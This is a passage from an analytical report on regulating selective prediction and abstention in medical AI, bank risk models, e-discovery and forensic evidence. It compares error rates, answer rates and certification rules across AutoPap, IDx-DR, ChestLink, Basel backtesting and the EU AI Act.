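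The error rate can rise even when the answer rate is capped. If disease becomes twice as common among a laboratory's patients and AutoPap ranks slides as well as before, the unread quarter will contain roughly twice as many abnormal slides. The compulsory second review wouldn't reveal this increase, since in the trial it covered the highest-ranking slides. To measure errors among cleared slides, a laboratory would need someone to read a random sample of them from the archive.

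The machine also fails to process some slides. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, a study of 9,665 specimens collected in 2000 and 2001, it could not process 10.1% of them. At that rate, a laboratory using the full 25% allowance would leave only 22.5% of all its slides unread.

The FDA dealt with one kind of distribution shift by licensing AutoPap for particular inputs. The manufacturer needed a further approval before AutoPap could be used on slides made with a different preparation method, AutoCyte Prep. The text of that approval, reproduced on PubAnnotation, sets the same limits of 25% and 15%. Another preparation method required its own approval in 2016. Separate approvals protect against changes that a laboratory makes knowingly, but not against a gradual change in its patients.

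### A British trial with a different result

*MAVARIC*, a trial in England, later tested AutoPap's successor, BD FocalPoint, alongside a competing system. The trial collected 73,266 samples from women attending routine screening, and staff read 48,578 of them both manually and with automated assistance. Assisted reading found 8% fewer cases of moderate precancerous change or worse than manual reading did, which lowered sensitivity by 6.3 percentage points.

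Clearing slides without human review ("No further review") would have missed fewer than 1% of these cases if laboratories had restricted it to routine screening samples. In most of the missed cases, the system had shown the abnormality to a reader, who failed to recognise it. The systems in this trial directed readers to selected parts of each slide, whereas the 1998 procedure gave technicians a score and left them to screen the slide themselves. A regulator who had measured only the machine's own errors would have approved the British arrangement with confidence.

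The trial's authors saw no justification for introducing assisted reading but thought "no further review" worth considering as a way to save staff time. The NHS screening programme then approved only that function, according to a distributor's announcement in LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*. BD, which now owns the product, still advertises the option to leave up to 25% of slides unread. Some later systems lack this function. FDA reviewers, for example, classed the algorithm in Hologic's Genius system as assisting people who examine digital images of the slides.

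### IDx-DR and patients without a result

In April 2018, twenty years after AutoPap, the FDA authorized IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software analyzes the photographs without needing a doctor to interpret them. It reports one of three results: more than mild disease, no more than mild disease, or insufficient image quality.

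IDx-DR abstains when an input is unusable, as novelty rejection does, whereas most selective classifiers abstain when a case is doubtful. One algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view of the photographs, and a separate one makes the diagnosis. If the photographs pass the first check, the patient gets an answer even when the diagnosis is borderline.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre established the right answer for 852 of them by grading separate, more detailed images. IDx-DR gave a diagnosis for 819 of those 852, an answer rate of 96.1%, reported as "imageability".

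Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detected, was 87.2% after a statistical adjustment, against a target of 85%. Specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity was at least 85%.

These targets allow an error rate far above 1%. The system missed 25 of 198 people with the disease and gave false alarms to 65 of 621 without it, so 90 of its 819 answers were wrong, or 11%. The binomial bound turns this into a ceiling of about 13% with 95% confidence. Among the 581 people it cleared, 25 had the disease, or 4.3%. (The trial deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes, so this share would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic.)

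A strict ceiling on selective risk would have kept IDx-DR off the market, and patients might have been worse off. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading standard. They report that fewer than half of people with diabetes attend the recommended eye examinations. For someone who would otherwise not be examined, a test that misses one case in eight could be a large improvement.

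### How the missing results change the score

The published sensitivity leaves out the 33 people for whom IDx-DR gave no diagnosis, ten of whom had the disease. If these ten count as errors, sensitivity falls to 173 out of 208, or 83.2%, which is below the target. If the clinic refers all ten to a specialist, the system and the referrals together detect 183 out of 208, or 88.0%.

The second calculation is fairer only if clinics make the referrals. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), warns that patients without a result should always be retested or referred immediately. It explains that when the system can't get a result even after eye drops have widened the pupils, the patient may have advanced retinopathy or a cataract.

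The summary includes another worst-case sensitivity, 80.7%, which is easy to mistake for this one. That would be the sensitivity if the system were wrong about everyone the reading centre could not grade, and it excludes the people IDx-DR declined.

Abstention affected some groups more than others. Cataracts and other lens opacities make the retina hard to photograph. The analysis left out 73 people because IDx-DR gave no result or the reading centre could not grade them. Of these, 48% had lenses that were cloudy or impossible to assess, compared with 10% of everyone else. Black participants made up 47% of the people left out and 28% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a direct comparison of those two shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. A subgroup analysis restricted to answered cases would not detect these differences in who was left out.

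For a 2022 update, the manufacturer replaced the algorithm that checks image quality and made the answer rate one of three main endpoints, alongside sensitivity and specificity. It ran the old and new versions on images from the original trial. The FDA's summary, in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), gives three sensitivity figures.

| Treatment of people without a result | Old version | New version |
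|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Counted as wrong | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Counted as right | 87.7% | 88.2% |

The new version declined 41 people and the old one 31. It looks slightly better if the calculation leaves these people out and slightly worse if they count as errors. The differences are small enough to be chance, but a manufacturer could use the same effect on purpose, by declining more of the patients its software tends to get wrong. (The old version scores 85.2% here, not 83.2%, because this analysis counts five people with the disease among those it declined.)

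The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests already warns against discarding equivocal results, which are neither positive nor negative, when calculating a test's accuracy. A regulator could apply the same principle to abstention by requiring all three rows of the table.

The answer rate also depends on how much effort staff put into taking the images. The new version could analyse images from 65% of people at the first attempt, without eye drops, and from 95% after repeated attempts, with drops where necessary. A clinic that stopped after one attempt would have to refer about a third of its patients for lack of a usable image, seven times as many as a clinic that kept trying.

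Later devices for the same disease can also return "insufficient quality" as a result. One of them, from AEYE Health, detected 94.7% of cases in a trial with 531 people, according to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics (2022), and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 85%. The FDA's rules for this class of device require manufacturers to report accuracy with confidence intervals, but set no minimum for sensitivity, specificity or the answer rate.

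### ChestLink in three countries

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, comes closer to a textbook selective classifier. It writes the final report, without a radiologist, for chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to people. The software received its CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union, in March 2022. Before it works alone at a hospital, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's old X-rays, and then radiologists check its reports during a supervised phase.

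Researchers in Denmark, Finland and the UK have tested ChestLink on past X-rays. In the table, an error is an X-ray that ChestLink cleared but that was abnormal by the study's reference standard.

| Study | X-rays | Cleared by ChestLink | Errors among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,529 | 130 (8.5%) | 10 (7.7%) |
| Finland | 9,579 | 1,701 (17.8%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| UK | 82,761 | 9,821 (11.9%) | 426 (4.3%) |

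The Danish group, led by Louis Plesner of the University of Copenhagen, had two chest radiologists review every X-ray and a third settle disagreements. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports a sensitivity of 99.1% and quotes Plesner as saying that the team found no X-ray on which the software had made a major mistake. Both statements are compatible with an error rate of 7.7% among the X-rays the software cleared. It missed only ten of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but it cleared so few X-rays that those ten made up one in 13 of its reports.

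The Finnish study probably underestimated ChestLink's error rate. It found nine errors in 1,701 answers, which gives a ceiling of 0.92% with 95% confidence and appears low enough for a 1% certificate. The figures come from Oxipit, which supplied the software to researchers at Oulu University Hospital, though the researchers say they worked impartially and without funding. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, point out that experts reviewed an X-ray only when ChestLink disagreed with the original radiologist's report. If both had missed a tumour, the study counted ChestLink's answer as right. The AutoPap trial also reviewed only disagreements, but it was comparing two procedures, whereas estimating an error rate requires checking agreements as well.

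The British study, a conference presentation summarized in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, compared ChestLink's results with clinicians' reports. They differed on 426 of the X-rays that ChestLink classified as normal, but the researchers considered only 15 of these differences clinically significant. The error rate is therefore 4.3% if every difference counts as an error and 0.15% if only the clinically significant ones do. A manufacturer could obtain a certificate for an error rate of at most 1% under the second definition but not the first, so a regulator has to settle the definition before testing.

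British hospitals also face a legal obstacle, because the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require them to ensure that each X-ray has a recorded clinical evaluation. The usual reading is that a person authorized by the hospital must make that evaluation. If so, ChestLink could draft a report on a normal X-ray, but someone would still have to take responsibility for it, and the hospital would lose much of the time saved.

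### The cost of clearing more X-rays

Schalekamp and colleagues tested a different product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, at two settings. Lunit designed it to find ten kinds of abnormality, not to clear normal X-rays, so the researchers treated an X-ray as normal if its highest abnormality score was low enough. Three chest radiologists judged 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals.

At a cautious setting, the software cleared 314 X-rays and missed urgent findings in four of them (1.3%). At the manufacturer's default setting, it cleared 753 and missed urgent findings in 28 (3.7%). The rate was higher still among the 439 additional X-rays cleared at the default setting, 24 of which (5.5%) had urgent findings.

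One of the four urgent misses at the cautious setting was a mass near the root of the lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The researchers suggest the software may have missed the mass because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. No threshold can fully protect against a disease the software was not built to look for. They also chose the cautious setting on the same X-rays they used to test it, so a certificate would need a fresh sample.

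### Why sensitivity and selective risk can disagree

ChestLink's error rate also depends on the mix of patients. In the Danish study, 72% of X-rays were abnormal, and ChestLink cleared 0.9% of the abnormal ones and 28% of the normal ones. If it cleared X-rays at the same rates in a screening clinic where 5% were abnormal, it would clear about 266 of every 1,000, and fewer than one of those would be abnormal. The selective risk would be 0.17%, compared with 7.7% in the Danish study.

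When disease is rare, a test can have a low selective risk and still miss much of the disease. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays without a radiologist. In one Indian study of about a million X-rays, the software cleared 99.8%. By the review's counts, only 0.1% of the cleared X-rays were abnormal, but those 1,011 X-rays made up a third of the 3,033 abnormal ones in the study. A program that called every X-ray normal would have had an error rate of 0.3%, so it could have decided every case and met a 1% ceiling on selective risk without detecting any disease. For screening, a regulator would therefore need to set a minimum sensitivity as well as a maximum selective risk.

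Across the review, the share of X-rays sorted automatically ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, and the pooled sensitivity was 97.8%. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They rated five of the 11 studies at high risk of bias, and only two studies were prospective. The largest real-world study in the review was their own. The shares are also not all comparable, since the review's 28% for ChestLink in Denmark is a share of normal X-rays, not of all X-rays.

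### Setting thresholds at each hospital

If error rates depend on each hospital's patients, a single threshold set at the factory cannot guarantee the same error rate everywhere. Conformal triage, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stuart Pomerantz and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets the thresholds on labelled scans from the hospital that will use the model. It sorts patients into three groups:

1. Patients with scores below a lower threshold are low-risk. The hospital chooses how many of them must truly be free of the disease, such as 99%.
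2. Patients with scores above an upper threshold are high-risk. The hospital chooses how many of them must truly have the disease.
3. The model abstains on everyone in between, and a radiologist reads their scans.

The method controls the error rate within each answered group, so many correct low-risk answers cannot hide a high rate of false alarms. But it does not limit the share of all diseased patients who end up in the low-risk group, so sensitivity needs a separate check when disease is rare.

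ChestLink's trial run on a hospital's old X-rays could supply the data. If the software clears 12% of X-rays, as in the UK, a hospital would need about 2,500 past X-rays to get 299 cleared ones, the minimum needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate among cleared X-rays is below 1%. Radiologists would re-read only those 299, without seeing the original reports. If they found an error, the hospital could apply a stricter threshold to a fresh sample or keep radiologists reading every X-ray. A small clinic might take a long time to collect enough cases, and it would have to repeat the test after a change in its patients or equipment.

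### What the licences fixed

| | AutoPap (US, 1998) | IDx-DR (US, 2018) | ChestLink (EU, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on errors | None for cleared slides; AutoPap and staff outperformed usual practice in a trial | Trial targets for sensitivity and specificity | Not public |
| Confidence level | Statistically significant improvement | 95% intervals reported, but the lower end for sensitivity fell below the target | Not public |
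| Answer rate | Maximum of 25% | 96.1% measured; no minimum in the rules for the device class | Varies by hospital |
| Declined cases | Manual reading, with a second review of at least 15% of all processed slides | Immediate retest or referral | Radiologist reads them |

Neither American licence capped the error rate among answered cases, though the FDA had the data to calculate that rate for IDx-DR. IDx-DR came closest to having a minimum answer rate. In one study, its manufacturer aimed to show that newly trained staff could get usable photographs from at least 80% of patients, and succeeded. That goal applied only to the study, so a clinic whose answer rate later fell to 70% would not have breached it.

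ChestLink's entries are blank because European law requires manufacturers to publish a summary of clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, and ChestLink is neither. Oxipit may have met a strict statistical target to get its certificate, but a hospital could not confirm this from public documents. By contrast, the FDA's published summaries made it possible to recalculate IDx-DR's sensitivity with the missing patients included.

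More recent FDA guidance would make a certificate easier to fit into the existing system. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals, report it for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor it after release. These recommendations are not legally binding, and they don't set a maximum error rate or a minimum answer rate.

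Separate guidance from December 2024 covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, and the changes can differ between hospitals. Such a plan could include local thresholds. It would have to state how many labelled cases each hospital needs, who labels them, which statistical test the threshold must pass, and that the software stays under supervision at any hospital where the threshold fails.

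## Statistical standards already applied in banking and in court

Since the late 1990s, banking supervisors have checked a numerical claim about how often banks' models fail. Under rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, a large bank may use its own model to help calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses. The bank must count the days on which the model's forecast fails, and too many failures raise its capital requirement. The forecast should hold on 99% of days, which is close to a set coverage claim, although these models never abstain.

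### Counting failed forecasts

Each evening a bank's model calculates value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that the bank's current positions should exceed on only 1% of days. If VaR is $50 million and the positions lose $60 million the next day, the bank records an exception. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the bank counts its exceptions every quarter over the most recent 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions over that period.

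The count places the bank in a green, yellow or red zone and sets the multiplier the bank applies to its risk figure to get its capital requirement. The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps these zones but calls the middle one amber.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in current Basel text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
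| 5 | Yellow (amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow (amber) | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow (amber) | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow (amber) | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow (amber) | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The newer multipliers are lower because they apply to a different figure, expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. The test still counts VaR exceptions, and the penalty can still raise the multiplier by up to a third. Many countries have not yet made the change. In March 2026, US regulators proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026). The EU has postponed its version until January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026).

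In the 1996 framework, a bank in the yellow zone has to use the higher capital multiplier unless it can show that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic. The current text adds a rule that any trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year loses the use of its model and has to fall back on the regulators' standard formula to calculate capital.

Supervisors can enforce these requirements because the outcome is known the next day and the rule specifies in advance how many exceptions are permitted and what happens if a bank exceeds that number. A bank also can't improve its record by not forecasting on a turbulent day, because a missing VaR figure counts as an exception.

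Regulators had to settle what counts as a loss. Including fees in trading results can hide a loss on the bank's positions, and trades made during the day can create or cancel one. The current rules exclude fees and require two counts, one using the day's actual result and one using the result the bank would have had if it had left its positions unchanged. The larger count determines the zone.

### What 250 days can show

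A year of data is too little to separate good models from mediocre ones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chances of misclassifying a model, assuming that each day is independent. An accurate model has five or more exceptions, and so leaves the green zone, 10.8% of the time. A model with true coverage of 98%, which has twice as many exceptions as it should, stays green 43.9% of the time, and one with 97% coverage stays green 12.8% of the time.

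The Committee created a middle zone because it concluded that no single cut-off would reject the inaccurate models without also rejecting many accurate ones. A result in the red zone is much stronger evidence that a model is inaccurate, since an accurate model has only about a 0.03% chance of reaching ten exceptions.

A green result is therefore much weaker than a certificate. For a bank with four exceptions in 250 days, the binomial upper bound on the true exception rate is 3.6% at 95% confidence. Certifying a rate of at most 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 days without an exception. The Basel rules treat a model as accurate until enough exceptions accumulate. That may be tolerable for a bank, which holds several times its VaR in capital, but a patient has no similar protection against a wrong diagnosis.

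Despite the penalties, a bank can also gain slightly by understating risk. Suppose daily results follow a bell curve and a bank's VaR is 12% too low, which gives 98% coverage. Under the 1996 scale, the Committee's probabilities imply an average multiplier of 3.32 for this bank, compared with 3.05 for a bank with an accurate VaR. Its capital requirement would still be about 4% lower, because the multiplier applies to a smaller VaR, though supervisors could investigate the model or withdraw permission to use it. A loss just above VaR also counts the same as one ten times larger.

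### Exceptions in 2008 and 2020

The assumption that days are independent failed in the financial crisis. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was roughly twice what it needed to be. During the crisis, three banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%.

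Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exception rates statistically indistinguishable from 1%. Almost all of the exceptions came during the crisis, so a correct long-run average hid a long streak of failures, as it can with the adaptive methods of Gibbs and Candès. By late 2007 UBS had already reported 16 exceptions, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net.

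The models were slow to react. Most of the banks estimated risk from market movements over the previous one to five years, and they added new data about a month late on average. O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' models with GARCH, a standard method that responds quickly to volatility. GARCH also had too many exceptions in the crisis, but it had fewer than the banks' models, and its exceptions did not cluster. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second capital charge based on a period of severe market stress, so that capital would no longer depend only on recent conditions.

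Exceptions surged again in March 2020. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) counted 57 in the first quarter at nine of the largest US banks, about ten times the number expected from accurate models. They clustered this time too. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (Anderson and Mawhirter, 2023) found that exceptions in the previous ten business days helped predict new ones.

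The rule would have raised the banks' capital requirements by about $3.3 billion, but US regulators suspended it. They first capped each bank's multiplier at its level at the end of 2019, then removed all exceptions between 6 and 27 March 2020 from the count. In the UK, the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks temporarily offset the increase.

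The regulators had a reasonable case for leniency. Higher requirements might have led banks to cut lending just as the economy was collapsing, and the 1996 framework allowed leniency after a sudden change in the markets. Abboud and colleagues also tested GARCH on a simple portfolio of shares and bonds. The best version had six exceptions in the quarter, while the banks averaged 6.3 on far more complicated portfolios.

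That comparison shows that the banks' models were no worse than a good alternative, but a 99% forecast still failed far more than 1% of the time. Part of the problem may also have been correctable. When Abboud and colleagues gave GARCH week-old market data and did not update its settings, it had 11 exceptions instead of six. A medical regulator would face the same choice if a pandemic made certified models fail at many hospitals at once. It could excuse the manufacturers from a penalty but would still need to stop the models from answering, because patients would be getting wrong answers.

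Penalties can also make forecasts too cautious. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that banks' VaR was too high again after the financial crisis. A manufacturer facing a strict error limit could similarly have its model decline cases it could answer safely.

### Guidance without a number

The exception count covers only trading risk. For most other bank models, including those that score loan applicants, US regulators rely on guidance that sets no error limit. The Federal Reserve issued this guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced their main guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026),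 Bulletin 2026-13, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

SR 26-2 recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but each bank chooses its own thresholds for acceptable performance. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads a bank to break the law or become unsafe. The 2011 guidance was also formally non-binding, but it called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new version sets no schedule, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out.

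The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a statistical model that predicts loan defaults, but not a language model that summarizes loan applications for a loan officer. The regulators still expect banks to control such systems under their general risk management. They said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI, but the request was still only planned in July 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

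A credit model would be harder to police with a Basel-style count even if regulators wanted one, because defaults can take years to appear.

### Automated property valuation

House valuations are easier to check because many homes are eventually sold. Mortgage lenders use automated valuation models to estimate home values, and six US agencies published a joint rule on the quality of these models in August 2024, which took effect in October 2025. Lenders must have controls designed to ensure "a high level of confidence in the estimates", protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law. Unlike SR 26-2, the rule is binding, but it does not define a high level of confidence. The agencies left lenders to set standards suited to their size and the risk of their transactions.

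The industry already has measures much like those of selective prediction. A model may return no value for an unusual home or one with too few comparable sales nearby. The share of homes it does value, called the hit rate, is an answer rate. Many models also attach a confidence score or a forecast standard deviation, which estimates how widely the percentage errors are spread. A lender can accept the model's value when this spread is small and otherwise send an appraiser.

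But a label such as "high confidence" can mislead. Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages, has used the label for estimates with a forecast standard deviation of up to 13%. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an estimate at that limit has a 44% chance of differing from the sale price by more than 10%.

A regulator could replace the label with a certificate. It could define an error as an estimate more than 10% from the sale price, then apply the binomial bound to a random sample of accepted estimates. Each estimate would have to predate the home's listing, because the asking price makes the sale price easier to predict. Homes that owners refinance without selling would still have no sale price to check against. A fall in the housing market could also make thousands of estimates wrong at once, as the crash of March 2020 did with banks' forecasts.

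### Sampling the documents that software discards

In large lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software can rank the documents so that lawyers read only those most likely to be relevant. A federal judge in New York approved this kind of review in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. The software in effect classifies every unread document as not relevant, so the other side needs some assurance that those documents don't include important evidence.

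The usual measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Because nobody knows how many relevant documents exist, the parties estimate recall from samples. In 2018 a federal court in Illinois set out a detailed method for *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about chicken prices. A party that used software to exclude documents had to draw 3,000 documents at random from three groups. An expert then judged them without knowing how the software or the first reviewers had classified them.

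The sample sizes in this table are the court's, and the other numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Reviewers marked not relevant | 150,000 | 500 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Software discarded unread | 800,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 8,000 |

The review found an estimated 45,000 of 56,000 relevant documents, a recall of 80%. The error rate in the discarded pile, which lawyers call elusion, was 1%. As in chest X-ray screening, that low rate still meant many misses, with 8,000 relevant documents discarded, a seventh of all the relevant ones.

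The estimate is also uncertain. With 20 relevant documents in a sample of 2,000, the 95% confidence interval for the number of relevant documents in the discarded pile runs from about 4,900 to 12,300. That range alone would put recall between 75% and 85%, before accounting for sampling error in the two smaller samples.

The court's order described recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but did not make the figure decisive. The number and importance of the missed documents also mattered, and the parties could take disputes to a court-appointed special master. The protocol therefore fixed the sample and the calculation but left the consequence of the result to judgment. This gives it less force than Basel's multiplier, but it also lets a court react to one crucial missing email, which would barely change the recall percentage.

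The method works just as well when a language model selects the documents, since the experts check only its decisions. The method is expensive, but it produces the correct answers that a regulator would otherwise have to wait for.

### When an examiner answers "inconclusive"

Forensic examiners also abstain. An examiner who compares two cartridge cases can conclude that the same gun fired both, that different guns did, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Researchers who know which guns fired the cases measure accuracy by testing examiners on them, and have argued for years about how to score inconclusive answers.

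In a 2014 study for the Ames Laboratory, David Baldwin and colleagues gave 218 firearms examiners 15 comparisons each. Of the examiners' 2,178 answers on cartridge cases from different guns, 22 were false matches, 1,421 were correct exclusions and 735 were inconclusive. In a 2011 study of fingerprints, Bradford Ulery and colleagues tested 169 examiners. On 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, they made 6 false matches, 3,622 correct exclusions and 455 inconclusive findings.

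| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate, firearms | Error rate, fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 22 of 1,443 (1.5%) | 6 of 3,628 (0.17%) |
| Counted as right | 22 of 2,178 (1.0%) | 6 of 4,083 (0.15%) |
| Counted as wrong | 757 of 2,178 (34.8%) | 461 of 4,083 (11.3%) |

Dropping the inconclusive answers gives the selective risk for these comparisons. It makes sense only alongside the answer rate, which was 66% for firearms and 89% for fingerprints. (The fingerprint figures also leave out prints that examiners had already judged unsuitable for identification, which is another form of abstention.)

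The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that some inconclusive answers are mistakes, such as when the marks are clear enough to rule out a match but the examiner does not. A study that never counts these answers as errors makes examiners look more accurate than they are, and an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would get a perfect score.

Alex Biedermann and Kyriakos Kotsoglou replied in 2021 that an inconclusive answer makes no claim about where the evidence came from, so it cannot be a false claim. Counting it as an error would also penalize examiners for caution when the marks are too poor to judge. Henry Swofford and colleagues took a middle position in 2024. They consider an inconclusive answer neither correct nor incorrect, but say it can be inappropriate if the examiner's method called for a conclusion.

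Their position fits abstention by models well, since a refusal may breach the rule meant to govern it without being a wrong diagnosis. But it doesn't justify ignoring the refusals. In the firearms study, examiners gave an inconclusive answer to 34% of the pairs from different guns and only 1% of the pairs from the same gun. Some laboratories don't let examiners rule out a match when the guns are of a similar type, which may explain part of the difference. If this pattern held in real cases, an inconclusive finding would be evidence in the defendant's favour, but a jury would probably take it as neutral.

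A jury most needs to know the chance that a declared match is wrong, which none of the three rates measures. In the firearms study, examiners declared 1,075 correct matches and 22 false ones, so 2% of their declared matches were wrong. In a third of the test pairs, both items came from the same gun. If that share had been a tenth and the examiners' error rates on each type of pair had stayed the same, about 8% of declared matches would have been wrong.

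Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches, so the average error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of the examiner in a particular trial.

### Error rates as a condition for evidence

American courts have no maximum error rate for admitting scientific evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit such evidence, but it did not explain how to count abstentions. Judges can still limit what an expert says. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled four to three that a firearms examiner should not have stated without qualification that bullets came from a particular gun. The majority was concerned partly about how studies of examiners' accuracy treated inconclusive answers.

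Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The proposed Rule 707 would extend these requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if they would apply to a human witness giving the same evidence. The proposed rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Supporters want to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by presenting a program's output directly. Critics worry that the rule would encourage this practice, leaving the other side with no expert to cross-examine. The rule could not take effect before December 2027, because it would still need approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress could block it.

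Rule 707 as published sets no maximum error rate, confidence level or minimum answer rate. If a program comparing cartridge cases got the same results as the examiners in the 2014 study, one side could cite an error rate of 1.0% and the other 34.8% from the same test, and the judge would have to decide which figure mattered.

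## What AI rules require, and what a duty to abstain would have to specify

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more than Rule 707. Companies must test high-risk systems against numerical thresholds before selling them, but each company chooses its own thresholds. The Act does not require a model to decline any case.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act's high-risk category includes many medical devices, credit scoring and systems that help judges research or apply the law. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank, must use the system as the provider intended.

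*Article 9* of the EU AI Act, on risk management, requires the provider to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A 1% ceiling on selective risk with 95% confidence would be such a threshold, but so would a 20% ceiling if the provider could argue that it suited the system's purpose. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the provider itself assesses the remaining risk and may not sell the system if that risk is unacceptable.

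Article 15 keeps the 2021 proposal's phrase about an appropriate level of accuracy. It requires the provider to declare that level in the instructions for use, but doesn't specify how to count declined cases. If a model declines 300 scans and makes 7 errors on the 700 it answers, its provider could declare an accuracy of 99%. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the system's limitations and any foreseeable circumstances that could change its accuracy. A careful provider would include the answer rate there, but the article doesn't list it.

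Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to abstention, but it lets the person abstain, not the model. Staff must be able to disregard the system's output, or decide not to use the system, in any particular situation. To do that well, a doctor needs to know when an answer is doubtful, and a confidence threshold could help by flagging such answers. Article 15 mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as a way to make a system robust, which could include sending doubtful scans to a radiologist. Neither article requires these specific measures.

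*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses measuring how effective oversight is in practice. For a model that abstains, this would include measuring people's error rate on the cases it declines.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For medical devices and other regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore put a credit model into service in November 2027 and run it for years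 without meeting these duties.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where the law on a product already gives equivalent protection. Medical device law could therefore replace parts of the Act for diagnostic software.

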